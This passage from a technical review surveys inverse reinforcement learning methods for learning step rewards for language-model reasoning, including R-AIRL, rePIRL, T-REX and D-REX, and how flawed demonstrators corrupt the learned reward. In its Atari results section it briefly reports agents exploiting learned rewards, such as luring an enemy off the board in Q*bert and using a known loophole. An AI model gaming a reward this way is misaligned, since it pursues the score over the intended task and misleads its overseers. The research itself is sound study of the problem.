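Li and colleagues make the link between fine-tuning and IRL exact. They start from inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method from 2021 that searches over action values Q instead of rewards. Any Q defines a soft value and a policy:

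$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_Q(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Here V(s) is the best achievable total of reward plus entropy from s onward. In text, with no discount, the reward implied by Q is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text with the new token added. If nothing penalises large rewards, the method maximises

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],$$

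averaged over the demonstrations. The sum is what the demonstrations earn under the implied reward, and V(s₀) is the most that any policy could earn, counting entropy. Maximising J therefore finds the reward under which the demonstrator comes closest to being soft-optimal.

The definition of π_Q says that Q(s, a) = log π_Q(a|s) + V(s). Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\sum_t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \big(V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_0) - V(s_T).$$

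A finished text has a value of zero, and V(s₀) cancels against the last term of J. This leaves the average log-probability of the demonstrations, the objective of supervised fine-tuning.

A language model already computes a number for every possible next token, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the same formula as π_Q. The logits can therefore serve as Q, and anyone who fine-tunes a model has also run this IRL method. Rearranging the equations gives the reward:

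$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is r plus potential shaping, so the log-probabilities of the fine-tuned model have the same optimal policies as r.

This algebra holds for any demonstrations, good or bad. The demonstrator's quality starts to matter when Li and colleagues call r the "task reward" in the last equation. By construction, r is a reward under which the fine-tuned model is soft-optimal. It is the true reward only if the demonstrator is soft-optimal under the true reward and the fine-tuned model has matched the demonstrator.

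### What a common flaw earns

A model fine-tuned perfectly on the people who drop the minus sign 70% of the time will drop it at the same rate. Its log-probabilities are −0.36 for dropping the sign and −1.20 for keeping it, a gap of 0.85 in favour of the error, as under the Boltzmann rule.

Li and colleagues then train the model further on a reward of this kind, in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, and save a copy halfway through.
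2. Let the current model write a response to each prompt.
3. Score each token by its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy.
4. Add up the scores from each token to the end of the response.
5. Raise or lower the probability of each token in proportion to its sum, then return to step 2.

It isn't obvious why this should improve the model at all. Suppose the reward were log π_SFT alone, and the objective included entropy, as the theory assumes. The objective would then be

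$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + H(\pi) = -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where H is the entropy of the responses. This is largest when π equals π_SFT, so the fine-tuned model would already be the best possible. The method can change the model because its objective leaves out the entropy, and the model then concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. That should help if the demonstrators' errors are rare and scattered. With the minus sign and this simpler reward, it would turn an error rate of 70% into one of 100%.

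Subtracting the halfway copy leaves a reward that favours whatever became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning. That can still include a bad habit that the halfway copy hadn't fully learned, as in the earlier example with ten wordings.

Li and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the mismatch between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's, but they measure that error relative to the reward that best explains the demonstrator, not the true reward. The proof also requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without one, so the two results don't apply to the same set-up.

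They also show that training on an inferred reward r̂ is safe if r̂ is accurate enough. If the total under r̂ rises by m, the true total rises by at least

$$m - 2T \max_{s,a} |r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)|.$$

For a 200-token solution and a largest error of 0.1, m must exceed 40 for the guarantee to be informative. A shared bad habit produces an error much larger than 0.1.

The experiments test instruction following, not reasoning. Li and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a collection of general instructions with model-written answers. GPT-4o compared the new models with the fine-tuned models on three benchmarks and preferred the new ones 55% to 67% of the time. Without the halfway copy, the win rate was between 40% and 51%, mostly because raw log-probabilities favour short replies. Li and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.93 to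 1, and 1 (no discounting) worked best for every model. In Xu and colleagues' grid worlds, by contrast, a shorter horizon helped.

These are solid results for general replies, but they don't show whether a false step in a solution would score well. The only evidence about that is the overtime problem with its altered digit. The solution to that problem also uses 5 hours of overtime without deriving it from 45 − 40, and the "5" still gets a fairly high reward. Li and colleagues count this as correctly recognising a valid step, but we would also expect it if the demonstrators often skip such steps, whether or not the reader can fill them in.

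### A classifier that compares answers

Fanconi and colleagues' 2025 version adapts the adversarial methods directly and uses the classifier's log-odds at each token as the reward. Every learner trace is a negative example, even if it is correct. The reward worked as a training signal on GSM8K, but often only about as well as fine-tuning.

The 2026 revision, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, names the method R-AIRL and changes the labels. It describes the demonstrator as approximately optimal, and the labels are where this assumption takes effect:

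- The positive examples are the demonstrations, plus any learner traces that reach the same final answer as the demonstration.
- The negative examples are the other learner traces, plus deliberately corrupted copies of the demonstrations.

On GSM8K, the corruptions flip an arithmetic sign, change a number slightly, or swap the final answer with an earlier number. For the other two datasets, MedReason (medical exam questions) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), a ChatGPT model writes plausible reasoning that leads to wrong options.

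The classifier first trains alone for 250 steps. In each of the 400 rounds that follow, the learner generates eight traces per problem, the classifier is updated three times on a mix of new and older traces, and the learner is updated once with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each trace's rewards with the average for the same problem. A *dense* reward scores every token, an *interval* reward scores blocks of 15 tokens, and a *sparse* reward is even coarser.

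Adversarial IRL penalises a learner for finding a better method than the demonstrator's. The new labels fix this by marking the learner's traces as positive whenever their answers agree with the demonstrator's. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, adding answer agreement raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding the corruptions barely changed accuracy but made the reward better at identifying correct traces.

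But answer agreement brings back much of what R-AIRL was designed to avoid. On GSM8K, the demonstrator's final answer is the reference answer, so comparing a learner's answer with it is the same check that an outcome reward uses. R-AIRL needs no separate verifier because the demonstrator's answer replaces it.

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt. The last column is for training on an outcome reward from an external verifier.

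| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
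| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in 7 of the 9 settings, and the sparse version alone beats it in all seven. The gains on GSM8K are large, but on the other two datasets the sparse version gains only 0.4 to 1.7 points, less than the margin of error. On the much harder AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved between 2% and 4% with either fine-tuning or R-AIRL.

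The dense reward, which comes closest to scoring individual steps, beats fine-tuning in only 4 of the 9 settings. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, it scores more than 30 points below fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes on single tokens, which make the learner's reward noisy. In some runs, the reward rose but accuracy didn't. The version that works best for training therefore gives the least information about which step was good.

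The learned reward is also useful for choosing among finished traces. With 16 traces per problem, picking the one with the highest average reward beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised the accuracy of the failed dense model from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below the 70.1% from fine-tuning. Majority voting, which needs no reward, is a fairer baseline than random choice. On GSM8K traces from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, voting gained 15.6 points, picking by the sparse reward gained 11.3, and voting weighted by reward gained 16.4. On GSM8K traces from Llama3.1-8B, the interval and dense rewards did better than plain voting, but on that model's MMLU-Pro traces all three rewards did worse.

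Fanconi and colleagues report no experiment in which the demonstrator's answers are wrong. A wrong answer does more damage here than in fine-tuning. Suppose the demonstration for Beth's problem ended in 5. Every learner trace that correctly reached 6 would become a negative example, and every trace that also reached 5 would become a positive one. With eight learner traces per problem, one bad demonstration could put the wrong label on nine traces, including the demonstration itself. If about 1% of answers are wrong, as on GSM8K, the classifier can probably treat them as noise. But if the demonstrators share a habit that leads to the same wrong answer on a whole class of problems, nothing in the training data would lead the classifier to treat those answers as noise.

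### Finding an error that someone inserted

To test whether the reward can be used to find a bad step, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K traces, inserted one wrong number or operator into each, and left the final answer unchanged. They then found the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens. The chance levels in the table are calculated from their reported gains over chance.

| Reward and allowed distance | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
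|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, within 1 token | 47.6% (chance 11.4%) | 65.8% (chance 12.1%) | 62.0% (chance 11.7%) |
| Dense, within 7 tokens | 54.9% (chance 31.3%) | 80.6% (chance 33.1%) | 70.3% (chance 31.8%) |
| Interval, within 7 tokens | 65.5% (chance 52.3%) | 86.1% (chance 56.0%) | 78.9% (chance 52.9%) |

The reward locates the error to within one token 65.8% of the time, compared with 12.1% by chance. This is a better result than the paper's headline figure of 86.1%, because guessing would already achieve 56% on that test. It is also the strongest evidence in the three papers that a reward can identify an invalid step even when the answer is right.

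However, the inserted errors are of the same kinds as the corruptions the classifier trained on, so the test shows only that it can find changed numbers and flipped signs in new problems. We don't know whether it can find a step that does correct arithmetic on the wrong quantity, which was the most deceptive kind of error in Puduppully and colleagues' traces. Fanconi and colleagues show some examples where the reward falls at a model's own mistakes, but don't count how often this happens.

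A reward that is good at finding errors is not necessarily a good training signal. The dense reward for Llama3.1-8B was the best at locating errors to within one token, but training on it gave 64.6% on GSM8K, slightly worse than fine-tuning.

### A verifier inside the method

Wu and colleagues presented rePIRL at ICML 2026 as a way to learn step rewards with as few assumptions as possible. It needs demonstrations, but no step labels, and no access to the demonstrator's policy or reward. It is a version of maximum entropy IRL, and it introduces a hidden variable o_t for each action in a demonstration. The variable is 1 if the action came from the demonstrator's policy "rather than a non-optimal one", and 0 otherwise. Its probability depends on the reward:

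$$p(o_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) \propto e^{r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

This definition contains the method's assumption that the demonstrator is good. It puts the demonstrator's actions in one category and non-optimal actions in another, so it cannot classify any of the demonstrator's actions as non-optimal. Training raises the reward of everything in the demonstrations.

The other half of each update lowers the reward of what the current reward predicts. Wu and colleagues estimate this half from the learner's own traces, giving each trace τ the *importance weight*

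$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\pi(\tau)},$$

where r(τ) is its total reward and π(τ) is its probability under the learner. They then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights.

With long texts, these weights can be extremely uneven. If two traces have the same reward and log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the rarer one gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight. Traces in these experiments can be up to 3,000 tokens long, so differences of this size seem likely, and a whole update may depend on one or two unusual traces. The weights would even out if the learner became soft-optimal for the reward. Still, Wu and colleagues found that using the weights worked better than leaving them out and updating the learner more often instead.

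Their actual algorithm has an ingredient that the derivation doesn't. In each round:

1. The learner writes four traces per problem.
2. A verifier gives each trace an outcome reward of 0 or 1.
3. Traces with wrong answers get importance weights, and the update lowers their reward.
4. Traces with right answers join the demonstrations, and the update raises their reward.
5. The learner trains on the outcome reward plus a small multiple of the learned process reward, 0.05 for one model and 0.1 for the other.

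rePIRL makes few assumptions about the demonstrator, but its main form needs a verifier. Its demonstrations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four traces for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. Wu and colleagues do not describe removing demonstrations with wrong answers.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. "Outcome reward only" uses the same learning algorithm, RLOO, without the demonstrations.

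| Training | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Fine-tuning on these demonstrations made both models worse. Beating fine-tuning is therefore not much of an achievement for a model that has already had extensive training, and this caveat also applies to R-AIRL's results. Comparing against the outcome reward alone is more useful because it shows what the demonstrations added.

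In mathematics, rePIRL's gain over the outcome reward alone is smaller than the average scores suggest. The 3-billion-parameter model's lead is 1.8 points (the paper's text says 2.8, but this doesn't match its table). About three quarters of that lead comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem exam on which rePIRL scored 10.0% and the outcome reward alone 3.3%, a difference of two problems. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the lead fell to 0.7 points, and the 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 3.2 to 1.2. The coding results look stronger, with both models gaining about 6 points on LeetCode problems.

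The most revealing ablation removes step 4, so that correct learner traces no longer count as demonstrations. The 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics average then falls from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as with the outcome reward alone. In this test, Claude's traces raised the average only when the verifier also added the learner's own correct traces. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which answers are right. It doesn't show that the demonstrations are useless, because the difference is small and again depends heavily on two AIME problems.

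Wu and colleagues also trained on the process reward without the outcome reward. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 13.6 points on MATH-500, reaching 59.6%, compared with 63.6% for the outcome reward alone. In another test, they froze a reward model from the main training and used it to train a new learner on MATH problems, with an extra penalty for answers in the wrong format. This worked about as well as using a verifier. The result is good evidence that the reward carries over to new problems, though the reward model had learned from traces that a verifier had sorted.

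The process reward was most clearly useful on problems that the model initially couldn't solve. An outcome reward gives almost no information on these problems because nearly every attempt scores 0, and training with it hardly changed accuracy for a long time. With the process reward, accuracy began to rise early.

### A right answer with one invalid step

The three methods would treat a trace with a right answer and one invalid step as follows. These are inferences from how each method assigns its scores and labels.

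| Method | The demonstrator wrote the trace | The learner wrote the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The step scores well if fine-tuning is making it more common | The same, whatever the answer |
| R-AIRL | The whole trace is positive | The whole trace is positive, because the answers agree |
| rePIRL | The whole trace is positive | The whole trace is positive, because the verifier accepts the answer |

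A step in a positive trace doesn't necessarily get a high reward. Suppose an invalid step occurs in 30% of the positive traces and 60% of the negative ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both will give the step log-odds of ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. Errors that usually lead to a wrong answer can therefore get low scores, even if some positive traces contain them.

A method that sorts traces by their answers can reward guessing. A solver who checks a few small cases and assumes the pattern holds will often get the right answer. If 40% of positive traces and 20% of negative ones contain such a guess, guessing scores +0.69. Guo and colleagues' graders rejected this kind of reasoning and found flaws in about half of the solutions they read that had correct answers. Sorting by answer would have labeled all of those solutions positive.

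Of the three methods, only R-AIRL can correct this, through its corrupted demonstrations. On GSM8K, some of these keep the right answer but still count as negative examples. On MedReason and MMLU-Pro, the corrupted demonstrations all lead to wrong answers, so they can't teach the classifier that a right answer may rest on bad reasoning. To penalise guessing, someone would have to write corrupted demonstrations that replace a proof with a guess, which requires knowing in advance that guessing is a flaw.

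Related methods also commonly rely on correct answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes another adversarial method, AIRL-S, that trains on traces filtered for correctness and adds an outcome reward. The paper's own method, like RARO, learns from final answers and does not evaluate the trace, so it would give an invalid step the same reward as a valid one.

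Even if rePIRL's process reward were correct for every step, it might not change the learner's behaviour much. With a weight of 0.05, a trace loses only 0.05 if its process reward is one point lower, but loses 1 if its answer is wrong. An invalid shortcut that lowers the process reward by one point would still increase the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a right answer by 6 percentage points.

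## Can a reward be recovered when no demonstrator is near-optimal?

R-AIRL and rePIRL compare final answers, so part of what they learn comes from outside the demonstrator's behaviour. Methods built for poor demonstrators also need outside information, ranging from a pass or fail label on each demonstration to an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Nearly all the experiments use simulated robots, grid worlds or video games, and only one, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, comes close to written reasoning.

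### Labels for success and failure

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses demonstrations labelled as successes or failures. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as a form of maximum entropy IRL in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner has to match the average features of the successes without matching those of the failures.

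This is enough to fix the minus-sign problem. If 70 of 100 demonstrators drop the sign and a verifier labels the results, all 30 successes keep the sign and all 70 failures drop it. Keeping the sign then gets the higher reward, although fewer demonstrators do so.

But each label covers a whole solution, so with this method, as with sorting traces by their answers, a guess that usually leads to the right answer still looks like good reasoning.

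Learning from failures alone is harder. Brown and colleagues mention a robotics method that does so, but a person first has to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots. This works for throwing a ball, where the right throw lies somewhere between the two, but a valid proof doesn't lie between two invalid ones in this way.

### Rankings

Brown and colleagues ask for a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward whose totals put the demonstrations in the same order. If R(τ) is the total reward of demonstration τ, the model of the ranking is

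$$P(\tau_j \text{ ranks above } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}},$$

and training maximises the log-probability of the rankings in the data. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but it now describes the person who ranks the demonstrations instead of the person who gave them.

Take two solutions that differ only in whether they keep the minus sign. If people who see both prefer the correct one 95% of the time, the learned reward for keeping the sign is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than for dropping it, however many demonstrators dropped it. If the people ranking the solutions share the habit and prefer the wrong one 70% of the time, the reward for dropping the sign is 0.85 higher, as before. T-REX therefore still assumes that people are competent at judging solutions, even if they are not competent at writing them. That is often a safer assumption, since many people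 who would drop the sign themselves would notice the error when comparing both versions.

A strict ranking also excludes the all-zero reward, which gives every demonstration the same total. The ranking doesn't show how much credit each line deserves, because potential shaping changes the totals of all solutions to the same problem by the same amount.

T-REX gets some information about credit by cutting the demonstrations into pieces. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, very few for a neural network, so Brown and colleagues trained on thousands of pairs of short snippets and gave each snippet the rank of its whole demonstration. For most of the video games, the snippet from the better demonstration never started earlier than the one from the worse, which favours rewards that rise as a game progresses. With worked solutions, this method would rank a muddled late passage from a correct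 solution above a flawless early passage from a wrong one.

They tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using partly trained game-playing agents as demonstrators and ranking their demonstrations by true score. They hid the on-screen score so that the reward network could not read it.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
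| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, while the adversarial imitation method of Ho and Ermon never did. This is strong evidence that a learner can surpass bad demonstrators if it knows which of them were better. However, a high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. On Q\*bert, the reward tracked the true score poorly, and the learner scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. On Pong, the reward was higher for long games that neither player clearly won. A reward learned from ranked solutions could easily be higher for longer solutions in the same way.

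T-REX scored zero on Hero, a maze game with several objectives. It also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, when the demonstrators were novice human players whose best score was 2,600. Brown and colleagues point to maze navigation and competing objectives as the common difficulty. Long solutions to reasoning problems, in which many steps pass before any reward, may resemble these games more than Breakout.

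The robot results were similarly mixed. With the worst set of demonstrations, a simulated cheetah that had travelled at most 12.5 units learned to travel 46.9. A four-legged robot had much better demonstrations, but its distance fell from 54.6 units to 7.3.

T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. On a hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, the majority choice matched the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. On Enduro, where agreement was 59%, T-REX scored almost zero.

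In another experiment, Brown and colleagues assumed that an agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, instead of using human rankings. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as true rankings. Developers could rank a language model's traces by training date in the same way, but the traces don't always improve. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training on outcomes often made the reasoning less important to the answer, and ranking by date would still place those later traces higher.

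### When the learner can beat the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition for surpassing the demonstrator. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and let e(s) be its error in state s. The learner's policy π̂ beats the demonstrator's policy π_E under the true reward R if

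$$J^{*}(R) - J^{\pi_E}(R) > \lVert \mu(\pi^{*}) - \mu(\hat\pi) \rVert_\infty + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_s |e(s)|.$$

The left side of the condition is the demonstrator's shortfall. The right side contains the largest difference between the best policy's feature expectations and the learner's, and a term for errors in the reward. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, because there is more room for improvement.

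The condition is very demanding for long tasks. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, the shortfall is at most 1. At γ = 0.99 the error term is 200 times the largest error, so the reward has to be accurate to within 0.005 in every state. Nobody could check the condition in practice either, because it depends on the best policy under the unknown reward. If it holds, a learner close enough to the best policy will beat a demonstrator who is far from it, but the condition provides no method for getting that close.

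The same paper has a more useful result on the number of comparisons. Each comparison between two demonstrations restricts the weights to one side of a plane. If these planes were random, each would remove half of the remaining possibilities on average, and seven would remove about 99% of the original possibilities. Real comparisons overlap much more, so seven is an optimistic count.

### Rankings made from noise

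Ranking demonstrations by hand takes work, so Brown and colleagues' D-REX generates rankings automatically. It trains a copy of the demonstrator by supervised imitation. The copy then attempts the task many times, taking a random action with probability η at each step, and η varies between attempts. D-REX ranks attempts with lower η above those with higher η and passes these rankings to T-REX. It assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more noise makes performance worse.

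D-REX beat the best demonstration on both simulated robots and on all seven Atari games except Pong. Its average gain over the best demonstration on the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q\*bert, where it exploited a known loophole. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. They prove that with three attempts at increasing noise, D-REX's loss places the middle attempt's total reward halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same totals as 0%, 50% and 100%.

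In ten games and robot tasks, they found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases. Their method estimates this curve and trains a reward to reproduce it:

1. Run adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy.
2. Add different amounts of noise to the policy and score the attempts with the rough reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores.
4. Train a new reward so that each attempt's total equals the height of the curve at its noise level.

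They also add noise while training the adversarial method, to make the rough reward more reliable on noisy attempts. On three simulated robots, the new rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.94 to 0.97, and policies trained on the new rewards did much better than those from D-REX.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
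| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one. A developer without the true reward couldn't make that choice. Their most convincing test used a real robot arm, which learned a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for ordinary adversarial IRL, and its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

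### Why noise may not suit reasoning

Adding noise can expose random errors, but not a habit that the demonstrators share. Suppose a policy trained to imitate our demonstrators drops the minus sign 70% of the time without noise. At noise level η, it drops the sign with probability 0.7 − 0.2η, so less noisy solutions drop it more often. D-REX ranks those solutions higher and therefore learns a reward that favors dropping the sign.

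We can work out how good. Suppose D-REX compares only attempts by the copy with completely random ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the best fit to the rankings is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid s) - \log u(a \mid s),$$

where u chooses uniformly at random. This is because the log-odds that one attempt came from the copy and the other from u are the difference between their totals under r. For the minus sign, r is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for dropping it and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for keeping it. The gap is 0.85, the same as under the Boltzmann rule. For text, where u is the same for every token, r is the log-probability reward that Li and colleagues obtained from fine-tuning, plus a constant for each token. In this case the artificial rankings have added nothing about which choice is correct.

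The successes on robots probably come from how neural networks generalise. A network that learns that fast runs are better than slow ones can extend this to speeds that no demonstration reached. Proofs have no obvious equivalent to speed, except perhaps length, which would be a bad quantity for a learner to extrapolate.

Random noise also produces the wrong kind of error in text. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 is nearly always nonsense. At η = 0.01, about 87% of 200-token solutions would contain at least one random token, so a reward trained on the rankings would mostly learn to detect gibberish. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the general point that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. Realistic errors, such as the altered numbers in R-AIRL's training data, would be more informative, but using them requires knowing which errors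 are realistic.

The S-shaped curve doesn't solve this either. It depends on a rough reward from adversarial IRL, which already favours whatever the demonstrators usually do.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people give demonstrations, their differences might reveal who is skilled. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i a bias b_i and a precision β_i. The demonstrator acts as if the reward were R + b_i, and chooses according to

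$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{R+b_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where Q is the soft action value from maximum entropy IRL. The method fits the shared reward and all the biases and precisions together by maximum likelihood. If θ are the weights of the shared reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \beta_i\,(\tilde f_i - \bar f_i),$$

where f̃_i are demonstrator i's average features and f̄_i are the model's prediction of them. Precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward. But precision is consistency, not correctness, and someone who drops the minus sign every single time is extremely precise.

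Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but that other rewards do too. Demonstrator i's behaviour depends only on the product β_i(R + b_i), so adding something to R and subtracting it from every bias b_i leaves that behaviour unchanged. Suppose three solvers with β = 1 behave as if keeping the minus sign were worth 2, 1 and −0.85 more than dropping it. The true value could be 1, with biases of 1, 0 and −1.85, or it could be −0.85, with only the third solver unbiased.

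Choosing between these requires a further assumption. If we choose the biases with the smallest sum of squares, the estimate is the average of the three values, 0.72, which has the right sign. If two solvers have the bad habit and the values are 1, −0.85 and −0.85, the estimate is −0.23, which has the wrong sign. So individual quirks can cancel out, but a habit that most of the solvers share will look like part of the goal.

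### One good demonstrator and several weaker ones

A company might have a few solutions from an excellent solver and thousands from ordinary ones. Poiani and colleagues study this case, assuming that one demonstrator is optimal and that we know an upper bound ξ on how far each of the others falls short.

The optimal demonstrator determines which actions are best but leaves the penalties ζ for all other actions open. The weaker demonstrators help to fill these in. If one of them sometimes makes a mistake and still does nearly as well as the best, the mistake can't be very costly. Suppose the optimal solver always uses method A, and a weaker one picks A, B and C 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time. With one choice per problem, the constraint is

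$$0.15\,\zeta_B + 0.05\,\zeta_C \le \xi.$$

For ξ = 0.03, method B is at most 0.2 worse than A, and C is at most 0.6 worse. For ξ = 0.15, the constraint rules out very little if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A weaker demonstrator is therefore informative only if they act differently from the best demonstrator and still do nearly as well.

Poiani and colleagues show that estimating the constraints can take many more demonstrations if the weaker demonstrators rarely choose some of their actions, as with method C here. Their approach still needs an optimal demonstrator.

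### Good enough for the demonstrator

Perhaps demonstrators aren't trying to be optimal. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people facing hard decisions settle for an option that is acceptable to them, which he called *satisficing*. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) build on this idea by training a policy to be acceptable to the demonstrator without trying to find out what the demonstrator's standard is. (This is a different Shah from the one who tried to learn demonstrators' biases.)

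This is possible if the learner does better in every respect. Describe a solution ξ by costs f_k(ξ), such as its number of false steps and its length. Its *subdominance* relative to a demonstration ξ̃ is

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)) + 1\big),$$

which is zero only if ξ beats the demonstration on every cost by a margin of 1/α_k. A solution with zero subdominance is acceptable to anyone who accepted the demonstration, whatever positive weights they give to the costs.

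Suppose the demonstration has two false steps and 30 lines, and the margins are one false step and ten lines. A solution with one false step and 20 lines has a subdominance of 0. A solution with no false steps and 40 lines has a subdominance of 2, because a demonstrator who cares mostly about length might reject it. The learner trains to reduce subdominance. Demonstrations that it already beats by both margins don't affect training, so nobody has to label bad demonstrations to exclude them.

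The outside information here is the list of costs and the knowledge that less of each is better. For reasoning, this nearly assumes the answer, because someone who could count the false steps in a solution would already have most of a process reward. The method also produces a policy without an explicit reward, so it can be used for imitation but not to learn what the demonstrator wanted.

### One constraint per demonstrator

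Kim and colleagues do try to recover the reward, and their method doesn't require an optimal demonstrator, a ranking or a model of errors. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a number ε_k and asserts that the demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than that. A reward R is feasible if some function v on states satisfies

$$v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - J^{\pi_k}(R)\big) \le \varepsilon_k \;\text{ for all } k.$$

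These are the linear constraints for an optimal demonstrator with some slack added. The factor 1 − γ puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Each demonstrator adds one inequality, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding a demonstrator therefore never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when some reward in the set would give that demonstrator a gap larger than the declared one.

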